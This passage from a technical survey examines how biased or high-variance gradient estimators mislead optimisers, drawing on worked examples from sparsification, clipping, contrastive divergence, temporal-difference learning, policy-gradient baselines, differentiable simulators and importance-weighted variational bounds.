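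where $f^*$ is the lowest value of $f$. More steps shrink the first term and a smaller step size shrinks the second, but neither affects the third. In the example above, $m=0$ and $\zeta^2=0.25$, so the bound approaches 0.35 in a long run. The actual value is 0.30.

No general theorem can make the third term smaller, because Ajalloeian and Stich construct a bias that stays within the limit and stops the optimiser exactly where the squared gradient is $\zeta^2/(1-m)$. On the quadratic, with $\zeta=0.5$, adding a proportional part with $m=0.75$ can move the stopping point's distance from the minimum from 0.5 to 1.

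The same floor on the gradient can mean a small or a large loss, depending on how curved the objective is. If the objective is a hundred times flatter, $f(\theta)=0.005\,\theta^2$, the same constant bias of 0.5 moves the resting point to −50, where the loss is 12.5, a hundred times higher than before.

### Bias that only slows the optimiser

If $\zeta=0$, the optimiser still reaches a point where the true gradient is zero, though it may need about $1/(1-m)$ times as many steps. For example, engineers training a model on many machines can save bandwidth by sending only the $k$ largest of the gradient's $d$ entries. For an exact gradient, this method has $\zeta=0$ and $m$ of at most $1-k/d$, so sending 1% of the entries could require up to 100 times as many steps.

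Ajalloeian and Stich tried this by training ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. Sending only the largest 1% of gradient entries eventually gave the same training error as sending all of them, while sending a random 1% slowed training much more. The runs used momentum, which the theorem doesn't cover, so they support its general conclusion more than its exact rates.

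Noise can turn this harmless bias into an additive one. Suppose three equally likely training examples have the gradients $(3,1)$, $(-2,1)$ and $(-1,-2)$ at the true minimum, which average zero. Keeping only the entry of each that is larger in magnitude gives $(3,0)$, $(-2,0)$ and $(0,-2)$, which average $(\tfrac13,-\tfrac23)$, so the optimiser moves away from the minimum. In the paper's small experiments with noisy gradients, this effect was too weak to matter, and the floor depended mainly on the noise itself.

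Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. It used an estimator that needs only values of $f$,

$$g=\frac{f(\theta+\tau u)-f(\theta)}{\tau}\,u,$$

where $u$ is a random normal vector and $\tau$ a small distance. The theory limits the squared bias to $\tau^2L^2(d+3)^3/4$, and the measured floor did grow like $\tau^2$. However, the test objective was quadratic. For a quadratic, the error in $g$ beyond the linear term is cubic in $u$ and averages to zero, so the estimator has no bias. The floor in that experiment must have come from variance, which also grows like $\tau^2$ near the minimum.

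### When the bias is not bounded

The theorem's most demanding assumption is that the limit on the bias holds wherever the optimiser goes. A check at the starting point can't establish this. For example, $f(\theta)=\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$ has its minimum at 3, and its true gradient is $\theta-3$. If an estimator returns $(\theta-3)-0.05\,\theta^3$, the bias is zero at $\theta=0$ and 2.5% of the true gradient at $\theta=1$. But at $\theta=3$ the true gradient is zero and the bias is −1.35. An optimiser that starts at 0 passes the minimum and then accelerates away from it.

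Even a bounded bias can make an optimiser diverge if the objective has a limited slope. Ajalloeian and Stich use an objective that equals $\tfrac12\theta^2+\tfrac12$ between −1 and 1 and $|\theta|$ elsewhere, so its slope never exceeds 1 in size. An estimator that subtracts 2 from the slope is negative everywhere, so $\theta$ increases forever, and eventually so does the loss. Near a bias of 1, a small change has a large effect. Subtracting 0.9 moves the resting point to $\theta=0.9$, while subtracting 1.1 leaves no resting point. The theorem still holds when the estimator subtracts 2, but with $\zeta^2=4$ it only guarantees a squared gradient of about 4 or less, and the squared gradient never exceeds 1 anyway.

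### Three sources of additive bias

Additive bias can come from many sources, including cutting short the differentiation of a long computation and some estimates of the KL penalty used to train language models. More recent work on biased gradients analyses several other cases.

Bias can arise when an optimiser differentiates only part of a model at a time. In independent subnetwork training, each of several machines receives some of the parameters, computes a gradient with the rest set to zero, and sends back the result. Shulgin's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026), shows that this can change where the method settles even when all the machines have the same data. For example, the objective $\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2-c\cdot\theta$ has its minimum at $\theta=c$. Suppose there are four parameters and four machines, and each machine doubles its one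 parameter and its one gradient entry to compensate for the missing ones. The machine with parameter $\theta_i$ then returns $2(2\theta_i-c_i)$. The average over the four machines is $\theta-c/2$, so the method settles at $c/2$, and its first step moves it away from the correct solution even if it starts there.

If $c$ is zero, the method finds the correct minimum. Shulgin proves this for a wider class of quadratic problems whose minimum is at the origin, so the bias wouldn't show up on a benchmark of that form. If the minimum is elsewhere, a smaller step size doesn't remove the error.

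Shulgin also considers using the average loss over random choices of submodel as the objective. The partial gradients are then unbiased. This new objective is useful if the finished model will also run with parts switched off, but adopting it doesn't bring the optimiser any closer to the minimum of the original objective.

Clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a chosen threshold, is another source of bias. Training methods that protect the privacy of individual records clip each example's gradient before adding noise. Suppose three examples have the values 0, 0 and 3, and the loss is half the average squared distance to them, so the minimum is at their mean, 1. With a threshold of 1, clipping limits the third example's gradient to −1, and the optimiser settles at 0.5.

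Some methods adapt the threshold to the current gradients, for example by setting it to their median length, but this makes the result worse here. Near the two examples at 0, the median length is $|\theta|$, so the third example's clipped gradient shrinks as $\theta$ does, and the optimiser converges to 0. Shulgin proves that clipping at a fixed quantile can leave a permanent bias, and that suitable schedules for the quantile and the step size remove it. In the private version, a higher threshold reduces the bias but requires more noise.

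A third source is an auxiliary quantity, which statisticians call a nuisance, that the objective depends on and that was estimated beforehand. The optimiser then follows an unbiased gradient of a slightly wrong objective. In *Stochastic Gradients under Nuisances*, Yu, Mehta and colleagues (2025) prove that it converges to a neighbourhood of the correct solution, and that the neighbourhood's size depends on how the objective uses the nuisance.

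For example, an analyst may want to estimate the effect $\theta$ of a treatment $x$ on an outcome $y$, allowing for background conditions $w$. The analyst can estimate the background's contribution $h(w)$, then choose $\theta$ to minimise the average of $\tfrac12(y-h(w)-\theta x)^2$. Suppose that $x$ averages 1 for every $w$ and has a variance of 1. If $h$ is 0.1 too high everywhere, the estimate of $\theta$ settles 0.05 too low.

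Another approach predicts both $y$ and $x$ from $w$ and subtracts the predictions from both before fitting $\theta$. If the true effect is 2 and both predictions are 0.1 too high, the result is

$$\frac{2+0.1\times0.1}{1+0.1^2}\approx1.99,$$

an error of only 0.01. Halving the errors in the predictions reduces this to about 0.0025, whereas halving the error in the first approach only halves its effect. The second loss has a property called Neyman orthogonality, which means that small errors in the nuisance don't change the gradient at the solution to first order. Yu and colleagues show that the neighbourhood then shrinks with the fourth power of the nuisance error instead of the square. The bias remains, but a better preliminary estimate reduces it much faster.

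### Updates that follow no objective

With two or more parameters, the average update $(g_1,g_2)$ may not be the gradient of any function. The mixed-derivative test compares $\partial g_1/\partial\theta_2$ with $\partial g_2/\partial\theta_1$, which are equal for the gradient of a smooth function. If they differ at some point, no function has $(g_1,g_2)$ as its gradient around that point. If they agree throughout a region without holes, such a function exists there.

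Geometrically, the test amounts to walking around a small square of side $s$ and adding up the component of $g$ along the path. If $g$ is a gradient, the sum is the total change in height, which is zero after a round trip. Otherwise, the sum is about $(\partial g_2/\partial\theta_1-\partial g_1/\partial\theta_2)\,s^2$.

An update can fail the test and still lower the objective. Many optimisers use a different step size for each parameter, which alone can cause a failure. For example, the gradient of $\tfrac12(\theta_1^2+\theta_1\theta_2+\theta_2^2)$ is $(\theta_1+\tfrac12\theta_2,\ \tfrac12\theta_1+\theta_2)$. Tripling the second entry changes the mixed derivatives from $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac32$. The new update still has a positive inner product with the true gradient wherever that gradient isn't zero, so small steps along its negative lower the objective.

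### The missing discount factor

The shortcut that Nota and Thomas analyse, in which a reinforcement-learning algorithm omits the outer discount factor, shows how little the test reveals about harm. In their two-state problem, the agent must choose the first action in both states to earn a reward of 1, and any other choice earns nothing. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of choosing it, each controlled by its own parameter. The discounted return is $\gamma p_1p_2$, where higher is better, and the two updates are

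$$\text{correct: }(\gamma p_1'p_2,\ \gamma p_1p_2'),\qquad \text{shortcut: }(\gamma p_1'p_2,\ p_1p_2'),$$

where a prime marks the derivative with respect to the corresponding parameter. The mixed derivatives of the shortcut differ by $(1-\gamma)p_1'p_2'$, which is positive for every $\gamma$ below 1, so no function has this gradient.

But the shortcut only multiplies the second entry by $1/\gamma$. For any $\gamma$ above 0, the update still points uphill on the true return, and the agent learns the right behaviour. The earlier example that leads to the worst policy has a single parameter, so its update is the gradient of a function, though that function is a bad objective. The proof that no objective exists and the proof of harm therefore come from different problems, and an update can have either property without the other.

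In the harmful example, the update applies the discount within each action's estimated value but omits the outer discount factor. At $\gamma=0$, the second action's estimated value therefore excludes the reward of 100 that follows it. Without the outer factor, the update gives that decision full weight, although the discounted objective gives it none. Nota and Thomas express this as a general identity, in which the shortcut improves the value of each state the agent visits but leaves out how changing the policy alters which states the agent visits.

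The choice $\gamma=0$ is extreme. For other values of $\gamma$, with the same rewards and timing, the shortcut's total is $(200\gamma-2)\,p(1-p)$, which points in the right direction once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.01. Nota and Thomas point out that similar failures can occur at 0.99 or higher if the task is long enough. Adding idle steps to their example gives such a case. Suppose $\gamma=0.99$ and the second decision still comes one step after the first, but the reward of 100 arrives 459 steps after the second. The first action then has a much higher undiscounted return and a very slightly higher discounted return, but the shortcut favours the second action.

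Of the eight papers behind the algorithms that Nota and Thomas reviewed, only one pointed out the omission, and two wrongly described their expressions as the gradient of the discounted return. In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Nota and Thomas limit the theoretical result to updates summed over whole episodes collected with the current policy. Algorithms that reuse old data or rescale the gradient need a separate analysis.

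### Contrastive divergence

Contrastive divergence is an older method in which the bias can grow as learning proceeds. Geoffrey Hinton introduced it in 2002, and it became a standard way to train restricted Boltzmann machines. These are networks with a layer of visible units, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units, with connections only between the layers. The machine gives a probability to every configuration of its units, and training tries to raise the likelihood, the probability it gives to the data. For the weight between visible unit $v_i$ and hidden unit $h_j$, the gradient of the average log-likelihood is

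$$\langle v_ih_j\rangle_{\text{data}}-\langle v_ih_j\rangle_{\text{model}}.$$

Each bracket is an average of the product. The first is over the training examples and is easy to compute. The second is over the machine's own distribution, and the work needed to compute it grows exponentially with the size of the smaller layer.

One can approximate the second average with a Markov chain, a sequence of random states in which each depends only on the one before. Each round samples the hidden units given the visible ones, then the visible units given the hidden ones. After enough rounds, the states follow the machine's distribution. Contrastive divergence starts the chain at a training example and stops after $k$ rounds, usually just one. The result is biased because the chain's state still depends on where it started.

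The smallest possible machine shows how the bias depends on the weights. Let it have one visible and one hidden unit, each equal to −1 or +1, joined by a weight $w$. With no other parameters switched on, the visible unit averages 0 under the model. If it averages $\mu$ in the data, the true gradient for a parameter that shifts it up or down is $\mu$. After $k$ rounds, a chain that starts from the data still has an average of $\mu\tanh(w)^{2k}$, so contrastive divergence returns

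$$\mu\left(1-\tanh(w)^{2k}\right).$$

At $w=1$ and $k=1$ this is 42% of the true gradient. At $w=3$ it is 1%, and even ten rounds give only 9%. Large weights make each unit nearly always match the other, so the chain barely moves.

In this tiny machine the estimate has the right sign, and the bias only slows learning. If a machine matches the data distribution exactly, a chain started from the data is already in the right distribution, so the average update is zero, as it should be. *The Convergence of Contrastive Divergences* (Yuille, 2004) gives conditions under which the method converges to the optimal solution with probability 1. Restricted Boltzmann machines may not meet these conditions, because a real machine usually can't match its data exactly, and the bias can then point in a harmful direction.

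On a standard test with 4-by-4 images of stripes, the likelihood of a machine with 16 hidden units first rises and then steadily falls if the chains are too short. As training increases the weights, the chain slows down and the bias grows, which is the kind of change that a fixed limit on the bias rules out. Longer chains raise the peak and lessen the decline, but ten rounds take almost six times as long as one.

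Fischer and Igel (2010) studied this decline on artificial data sets in *Empirical Analysis of the Divergence of Gibbs Sampling Based Learning Algorithms*, and found it especially when the target distribution was hard for the machine to learn. Practitioners can't normally see the decline, because calculating the likelihood of a machine of useful size takes too much computation. Many had instead watched the reconstruction error, which measures how far the chain's state after one round lies from the training example. Fischer and Igel found that this error doesn't rise when the likelihood falls, so it can't be used to decide when to stop training.

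The two-unit machine suggests why. One round changes the visible unit with probability $\tfrac12(1-\tanh(w)^2)$, which is 21% at $w=1$ and 0.5% at $w=3$. As $w$ grows, the chain stays closer to its starting point, which lowers the reconstruction error but also makes the gradient estimate worse.

Several remedies help only in part. Fischer and Igel prevented the decline in likelihood with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but only when they chose its strength carefully. If the penalty is too weak, the likelihood still falls, and if it is too strong, the machine learns little. In a separate study, *Training RBMs based on the signs of the CD approximation*, they used only the sign of each entry in the gradient estimate, reasoning that most signs are correct even when the sizes are wrong. The likelihood still declined. This can happen even when most signs are correct, because one wrong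 sign on a parameter that strongly affects the likelihood can outweigh many correct signs on parameters that have little effect.

In *Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines using Approximations to the Likelihood Gradient*, Tieleman proposed keeping the chains running from one update to the next instead of restarting them at the data. This persistent version outperformed the standard one in Tieleman's tests on modelling and classification, but Fischer and Igel saw the likelihood fall with it too. *Investigating Convergence of Restricted Boltzmann Machine Learning*, however, reports good results from simple variants without an extra penalty, provided the learning rate is suitable. Faster learning made divergence more likely. The bias makes failure possible, but whether it happens depends heavily on the settings.

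### Why contrastive divergence can cycle

Contrastive divergence also doesn't follow the gradient of any function, as Tieleman (2007) showed in *Some investigations into energy-based models*. Sutskever and Tieleman (2010), in *On the Convergence Properties of Contrastive Divergence*, prove this for the one-round version with binary units. The method leaves out how the parameters affect where the short chain ends, much as the shortcut in reinforcement learning leaves out how they affect which states the agent visits.

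Sutskever and Tieleman then construct a regulariser, an extra penalty function, that makes learning cycle forever. This can't happen with a true gradient flow, because an objective plus a penalty is another objective, which keeps falling until the flow comes to rest. The earlier spiral shows how a penalty can cause cycling when the updates don't follow a true gradient. The optimiser spiralled in to the minimum, and its average gradient was $(\theta_1-k\theta_2,\ \theta_2+k\theta_1)$, where $k$ now stands for the strength of the rotation. Adding the "penalty" $-\tfrac12(\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2)$ cancels the inward pull and leaves $(-k\theta_2,\ k\theta_1)$. With very small steps, the optimiser now circles the origin at a constant distance.

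That penalty rewards large parameters, which a designer would not normally want, and Sutskever and Tieleman call their own regulariser counterintuitive too. They also prove that for a large class of regularisers the update has a fixed point, where learning would stay if it arrived. The circling example also has a fixed point, at the origin, so having one doesn't guarantee that learning reaches it. Their result shows that cycling is possible, but the falling likelihood is better documented in practice.

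### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning also fails the mixed-derivative test, but it can still converge. The method learns to predict $V(s)$, the discounted reward that will follow state $s$. After moving from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it shifts $V(s)$ towards the target $r+\gamma V(s')$. The target depends on the same parameters as the prediction, but the update treats it as a constant.

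Consider three states visited in a ring, 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, with one parameter $\theta_i$ for the predicted value of each. The update moves $\theta_1$ in proportion to $r_1+\gamma\theta_2-\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ in proportion to $r_2+\gamma\theta_3-\theta_2$. The first expression changes with $\theta_2$ at the rate $\gamma$, but the second doesn't change with $\theta_1$, so the average update isn't a gradient. Let $e_i$ be the error in $\theta_i$. The inner product of the errors with the average update is proportional to

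$$-\sum_i e_i^2+\gamma\sum_i e_ie_{i+1}\;\le\;-(1-\gamma)\sum_i e_i^2,$$

where state 1 follows state 3. This is negative unless all the errors are zero, so small steps always bring the predictions closer to the correct values.

A similar argument covers linear models, which predict values from a limited set of features, if they learn from the policy's own experience and meet standard conditions on the features and step sizes. Nota and Thomas cite a limit on the error of the solution that depends on the discount factor. A short derivation gives one such limit, with each state weighted by how often the policy visits it. The solution $V$ is the model's closest fit to its own targets, and those targets are wrong by at most $\gamma$ times the error of $V$. Since the fitting step can't enlarge this difference, Pythagoras' theorem gives

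$$\text{error}^2\le(\text{best possible error})^2+\gamma^2\,\text{error}^2,\qquad \text{error}\le\frac{\text{best possible error}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}.$$

The error is therefore at most 2.3 times the best possible for $\gamma=0.9$, and at most 7.1 times for $\gamma=0.99$. If the features can represent the true values exactly, the bound is zero.

Whether temporal-difference learning converges can depend on where its training data comes from. Suppose that no state gives any reward, so all true values are zero, and that a model with one parameter predicts $\theta$ for one state and $2\theta$ for the next. If training uses only the first state, the average update at $\gamma=0.9$ is proportional to $1.8\theta-\theta=0.8\theta$, and the error grows without limit. In the policy's own experience, the second state appears as often as the first. If the episode ends there, the second state contributes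 $-2\theta$ times its feature value of 2, or $-4\theta$. The total is then $-3.2\theta$, and the error shrinks to zero. The guarantee also doesn't extend to nonlinear models in general. With neural networks, for example, temporal-difference learning can diverge even on the policy's own data.

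## How noise misleads even when the estimate is right on average

An unbiased estimator can still lead an optimiser to a wrong solution. Its errors average to zero over all possible draws, but a single run samples only some of them. Sometimes the average is right only because of rare, very large values that a typical run never samples. Smaller steps, larger batches and clipping prevent some of the resulting failures, but not all.

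### Noise that depends on position

Suppose the loss on one example is $\tfrac12xw^2$, where $w$ is the parameter and $x$ is 0.9 or −1 with equal chance. Since $x$ averages −0.05, the true objective is $-0.025\,w^2$. This has its maximum at $w=0$, so the optimiser should move away from 0. With a step size of 1, each step multiplies $w$ by $1-x$, which is either 0.1 or 2.

The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average of $w$ over many runs grows by 5% a step. But a typical run has about as many multiplications by 0.1 as doublings, and one of each multiplies $w$ by 0.2. After 100 steps, a typical $w$ is about $10^{-35}$ of its starting value, and only about one run in 36 million ends farther from 0 than it began. Those few runs have grown so much that they determine the average. The average of $w^2$ roughly doubles at every step, so the expected loss keeps falling even though almost every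 run ends at the maximum.

Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*, prove that for losses of this form and a step size $\alpha$, the run converges to 0 if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln|1-\alpha x|\big]<0.$$

In the example, this quantity is −0.80. The run stays trapped at the maximum because the noise is proportional to $w$ and vanishes there. Noise of a constant size would push the run off again.

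The run does escape if the step size $\alpha$ is below 1/9, because the product of the two multipliers, $1-0.9\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$, then exceeds 1. But even at 1/18, the best of these step sizes, a typical $w$ takes about 500 steps to double, and Ziyin and colleagues prove that other choices of $x$ can make escape arbitrarily slow. With larger batches, the run can escape even at a step size of 1. It stays trapped when each step averages nine examples but escapes with ten. Clipping has no effect near 0 because the gradients there are already short.

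Ziyin and colleagues added a fourth-power term that gives the objective two minima, at about ±0.71. None of the 2,000 runs ended at either one, although many had started close by. They also trained a network with two weights that predicts $w_2w_1^2$ for a label that is −1 or 2 with equal probability. The best prediction is ½, with a loss of 2.25. The runs reached that loss with a step size of 0.001, but with a step size of 0.1 all 1,000 runs ended at a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. Both weights were zero there, and the loss was 2.5. Ziyin and colleagues describe their constructions as toy examples far from practice, and leave open whether large networks behave this way.

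Noise can also drive an optimiser away from a good minimum. Suppose $x$ is 0 or 3 with equal chance, so that $w=0$ minimises the loss on every example. A step of size 1 multiplies $w$ by 1 or by −2. The average of $w$ halves in size at each step, but no run gets closer to 0, and a typical one moves away. A theorem reported in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) extends the logarithmic test to real networks using the Lyapunov exponent, the average logarithmic growth rate of a small displacement. A typical global minimum is stable under stochastic gradient descent if this exponent is negative, and unstable if it is positive. The theorem applies only close to the minimum, and using the exponent more widely remains difficult.

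### Early commitment in policy gradients

In reinforcement learning, the current policy determines which data the next update uses. Unlucky early updates can therefore keep the policy from collecting the data that would have corrected them.

Suppose an agent has two actions, worth 1 and 0, and takes the better one with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. It learns by natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the gradient so that steps don't shrink as the policy nears certainty. With a baseline $b$ and one sampled action, the estimate is

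$$g=\frac{1-b}{p}\ \text{ after the better action},\qquad g=\frac{b}{1-p}\ \text{ after the worse one}.$$

The average is 1 for every $b$.

At $p=\tfrac12$, a baseline of −1 gives an estimate of +4 after the better action and −2 after the worse one. A baseline of 2 gives −2 after the better action and +4 after the worse one. The estimates have the same average, variance and possible values, but they affect the next choice differently. With a baseline of −1, each action becomes more likely after the agent takes it. At a step size of 1, taking the worse action once lowers $p$ from 0.5 to 0.12, which makes the agent 88% likely to take it again. From the start, the agent has a 41% chance of never taking the better action. The average remains correct at $p=0.12$ only because the better action, if taken, would raise $\theta$ by almost 17. With a baseline of 2, each action becomes less likely after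 the agent takes it, so the agent keeps trying both.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call the first behaviour committal and the second non-committal. They ran the two-action problem 100 times at each of three step sizes, with a baseline of −1. As the step size increased, the share of runs that settled on the worse action rose from 5% to 14% to 22%. Smaller steps therefore reduce the chance of failure, but it stays above zero for any fixed negative baseline and any fixed step size.

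Larger batches reduce the risk but don't remove it. In the example with the 41% chance, drawing ten actions per step lowers the chance of never seeing the better action to $0.41^{10}$, about one in 7,000. Clipping makes the problem worse by adding bias. If estimates are capped at 2 in size, the average update becomes $2p-1$ for any $p$ below ½, which is negative and so favours the worse action.

Choosing the baseline with the lowest variance is not a safe rule. Chung and colleagues give an example with three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, where that baseline can lie below 0.7. When it does, taking the second-best action makes that action more likely, and they prove that the policy may settle on it permanently. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 has a higher variance but always favours the best action, and the policy is certain to converge to it.

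The proofs cover one-step problems, but a simulation suggests that the effect extends beyond them. An agent had to cross a grid of four rooms, passing goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 to reach one worth 1. When two baselines gave equal variance, the agent's actions became less varied sooner with the lower one, and it tended to earn less. With the lowest baseline, the agent ended up reaching no goal. It earned more with the highest baselines, but still fell short of the best policy.

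A later paper, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), proves that natural policy gradient converges to the best policy if the baseline is the current policy's expected reward, even though the variance of the estimates remains unbounded. In the two-action problem, the expected reward is $p$, so the updates are $(1-p)/p$ and $p/(1-p)$. Both are positive, so even a bad choice moves the policy in the right direction. The paper concludes that the baseline helps by making updates less aggressive, not by reducing variance.

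As another remedy, Chung and colleagues propose sampling actions from a separate policy that keeps trying every action, and using importance weights to correct for the difference between the two policies. In one-step problems with a single best action, this guarantees convergence for any bounded baseline, provided that the lowest sampling probability falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ steps.

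### Chaotic and stiff computations

Rare large values also arise inside the gradient calculation. Differentiating through a simulation of many steps multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. If each step magnifies a small change by a factor of 1.1, 400 steps magnify it by more than $10^{16}$. Tiny changes grow this way in a chaotic system, such as a robot whose legs keep striking the ground.

The pathwise estimator differentiates the rough function at each sample, so its variance can be high even when averaging over noise makes the objective smooth. For example, take the ripple $0.1\sin(100\,\theta)$ and add normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to $\theta$. The ripple averages out, so the true gradient is practically zero. The pathwise estimate still has a variance of 50, because the ripple's slope reaches 10. The score-function estimate has a variance of about 0.06, because it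 uses only the ripple's height, which never exceeds 0.1.

In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) measured this growth in Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The averaged loss looked smooth, but the variance of the gradient rose exponentially with the number of simulated steps. Training by differentiating through 400 steps failed at every setting they tried, including every combination of learning rate and clipping threshold. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that doesn't differentiate the simulator, easily did better. *PIPPS* (2019), a paper on learning control policies, explains why clipping fails here. Clipping shortens the step, but once the gradients are essentially random, so is the step's direction. The problem depends on the region of parameter space. When Metz and colleagues shrank the policy's initial weights a hundredfold, the gradients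 stayed under control.

In *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) describe a problem they call empirical bias, which is harder to notice than an exploding gradient. For example, an estimate that is 1,000 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise has a mean of 1 and a variance of 999. But about 90% of batches of 100 draws contain only zeros, so the batch's mean and measured variance are both 0.

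Simulated friction produces estimates of this kind. The friction force jumps when sliding changes direction, and many simulators replace the jump with a steep ramp. Suppose a ramp rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.001, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 is centred on it. The true gradient of the average is 0.40. The pathwise estimate from a single draw is 1,000 if the draw lands on the ramp, which happens four times in 10,000, and 0 otherwise. About two-thirds of all batches of 1,000 draws miss the ramp and return a gradient of zero with no apparent noise. A score-function estimate from 1,000 draws is typically within 0.02 of the truth. As the ramp narrows towards a true jump, the pathwise estimator's variance grows without limit. At a true jump, the estimator always returns zero, so it has no variance but is biased.

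The two estimators can therefore lead to different solutions. In one of Suh and colleagues' tests, an optimiser aimed a ball to transfer as much spin as possible to a pivoting bar. The best shots lie close to those that miss the bar. The pathwise estimator didn't capture the sudden drop in transferred spin when the ball misses, so the optimiser moved on to shots that missed and couldn't recover. With the score-function estimator, it stopped at a safe solution.

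Combining the two estimators does not automatically solve the problem. A common rule gives the pathwise estimate the share

$$\frac{v_0}{v_0+v_1},$$

where $v_0$ and $v_1$ are the measured variances of the score-function and pathwise estimates. If every draw misses the ramp, $v_1$ is zero and the wrong estimate gets all the weight. Suh and colleagues instead reduce the pathwise share when the two estimates disagree too much. This needs a tolerance that varies greatly between tasks. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, used values from 0.005 to $10^8$ when they repeated the experiments.

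Onoda and colleagues confirmed the failures near jumps and proposed a simpler check. If outcomes vary a lot across a batch, the gradients should vary too. With $\hat v$ for the measured variance of the pathwise gradients, $\bar g$ for their mean and $\sigma$ for the size of the added noise, the check requires

$$\hat v\;\ge\;2(1-c)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\sigma^2}-2\|\bar g\|^2,$$

apart from an allowance for sampling error. If this fails, the method uses only the score-function estimate. In the ramp example, a batch that misses the ramp has $\hat v=0$ and $\bar g=0$, but half its outcomes are 0 and half are 1, so the right-hand side is 0.35 for $c=0.3$. The check fails, as it should. That single value of $c$ worked on all the tasks from the earlier paper.

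Results in the same paper limit how far the earlier warning applies. Onoda and colleagues tested three standard simulated robots, including Ant, and weighted the two estimators by measured variance alone, separately at each time step. This matched or beat the more elaborate methods, even when the researchers made the ground contacts ten times stiffer for Ant and fifty times stiffer for Hopper, a one-legged robot. The method that checks for disagreement did no better than plain variance weighting, even with a tuned tolerance. In those tasks, ordinary variance was the main obstacle, and empirical bias seemed to matter little.

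### When the signal shrinks faster than the noise

An estimator's variance can fall while the estimator becomes less useful. Rainforth, Kosiorek and colleagues (2018), in *Tighter Variational Bounds are Not Necessarily Better*, found this in models with two networks. A generative network produces data, such as images, from hidden variables $z$, and an inference network proposes likely values of $z$ for a given data point $x$. The aim is to raise $\log Z$, where $Z$ is the probability that the generative network gives to $x$. Computing $Z$ exactly takes too long, so training raises a lower bound instead:

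$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K w_k\Big]\le\log Z,\qquad w_k=\frac{p(x,z_k)}{q(z_k\,|\,x)},$$

where the inference network $q$ proposes $K$ values of $z$. The weights average $Z$, and the bound gets tighter as $K$ grows.

Expanding the logarithm around $Z$ shows that the bound is approximately

$$\log Z-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{2KZ^2}.$$

The inference network affects only the second term, so its gradient shrinks like $1/K$. The noise in the estimate shrinks only like $1/\sqrt K$. If $M$ independent copies of the estimate are available for averaging, the scaling for large $K$ is:

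| | Generative network | Inference network |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the true gradient | constant | $1/K$ |
| Noise | $1/\sqrt{MK}$ | $1/\sqrt{MK}$ |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | $\sqrt{MK}$ | $\sqrt{M/K}$ |

Raising $K$ from 1 to 100 cuts the inference network's signal-to-noise ratio tenfold. Restoring it would require raising $M$ to 100 as well, for a total of 10,000 samples. Larger data batches help in the same way as a larger $M$. Smaller steps let the noise average out over time, but the number of steps needed grows in proportion to $K$.

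A larger $K$ helps the inference network in one way, because its true gradient then points towards proposals that estimate $Z$ more accurately. But in a test on a simple model with a known answer, the loss of signal outweighed this benefit, and the network's gradient estimate became almost as likely to have the wrong sign as the right one.

Rainforth and colleagues also trained models on handwritten digits, using 64 samples per image. The standard method put all 64 into one bound, trained both networks on it, and reached −86.11 on new images (higher is better). A variant kept that bound for the generative network but trained the inference network on the average of four looser bounds with 16 samples each. It reached −85.68 on the same 64-sample bound. Using the bound's own gradient for both networks therefore raised the bound less than using the looser bounds for the inference network. The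 estimated log-likelihood improved only from −84.52 to −84.40, which is within the variation between runs.

Later work reduces the problem by changing the estimator or the bound. *Learning with Importance Weighted Variational Inference* (2024) compares signal-to-noise ratios and proves an advantage for doubly reparameterised gradients, which apply the pathwise method a second time to a noisy term left in the ordinary gradient. *Control Variate Design for Score-Function Gradient Estimators in Importance-Weighted Variational Inference* (2026) studies score-function gradients for a wider family of bounds. As the number of samples $N$ grows, these gradients approach the gradient of a limiting objective, with an error of order $1/N$. For the standard bound this objective is $\log Z$, which doesn't depend on the inference network and so gives it no gradient. For other bounds in the family, the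 limit still depends on the network, so its gradient need not vanish, but the optimiser then follows a looser bound.

### Why less variance usually means more bias

Averaging more draws reduces noise but takes more computation, and a baseline removes only part of the noise. Most other methods that reduce noise with little computation change the estimate's average. In the earlier example of an estimate that is usually 0 and occasionally 1,000, the average of 1 comes entirely from the rare value. Clipping at 10 reduces the variance from 999 to about 0.1 and the average from 1 to 0.01.

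Some bias is nevertheless worth accepting if the aim is a small squared error. Suppose an unbiased estimate has mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, and we multiply it by $1-\delta$. The squared error changes by

$$\delta^2\mu^2-(2\delta-\delta^2)\,v.$$

For small $\delta$, shrinkage adds error from bias in proportion to $\delta^2$ but removes error from variance in proportion to $\delta$, so a little shrinkage always reduces the total error. Multiplying the whole gradient by one number is harmless because it only shortens the step. Methods that shrink some entries more than others, or that bring in a different gradient, are dangerous because they can change the step's direction.

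The same logic applies to mixing a noisy estimator with a biased one. In the first section's example, estimator A is unbiased and estimator B has a bias of −1. With 36 draws each, both have a squared error of about 1. Averaging the two estimates reduces the squared error to about 0.5.

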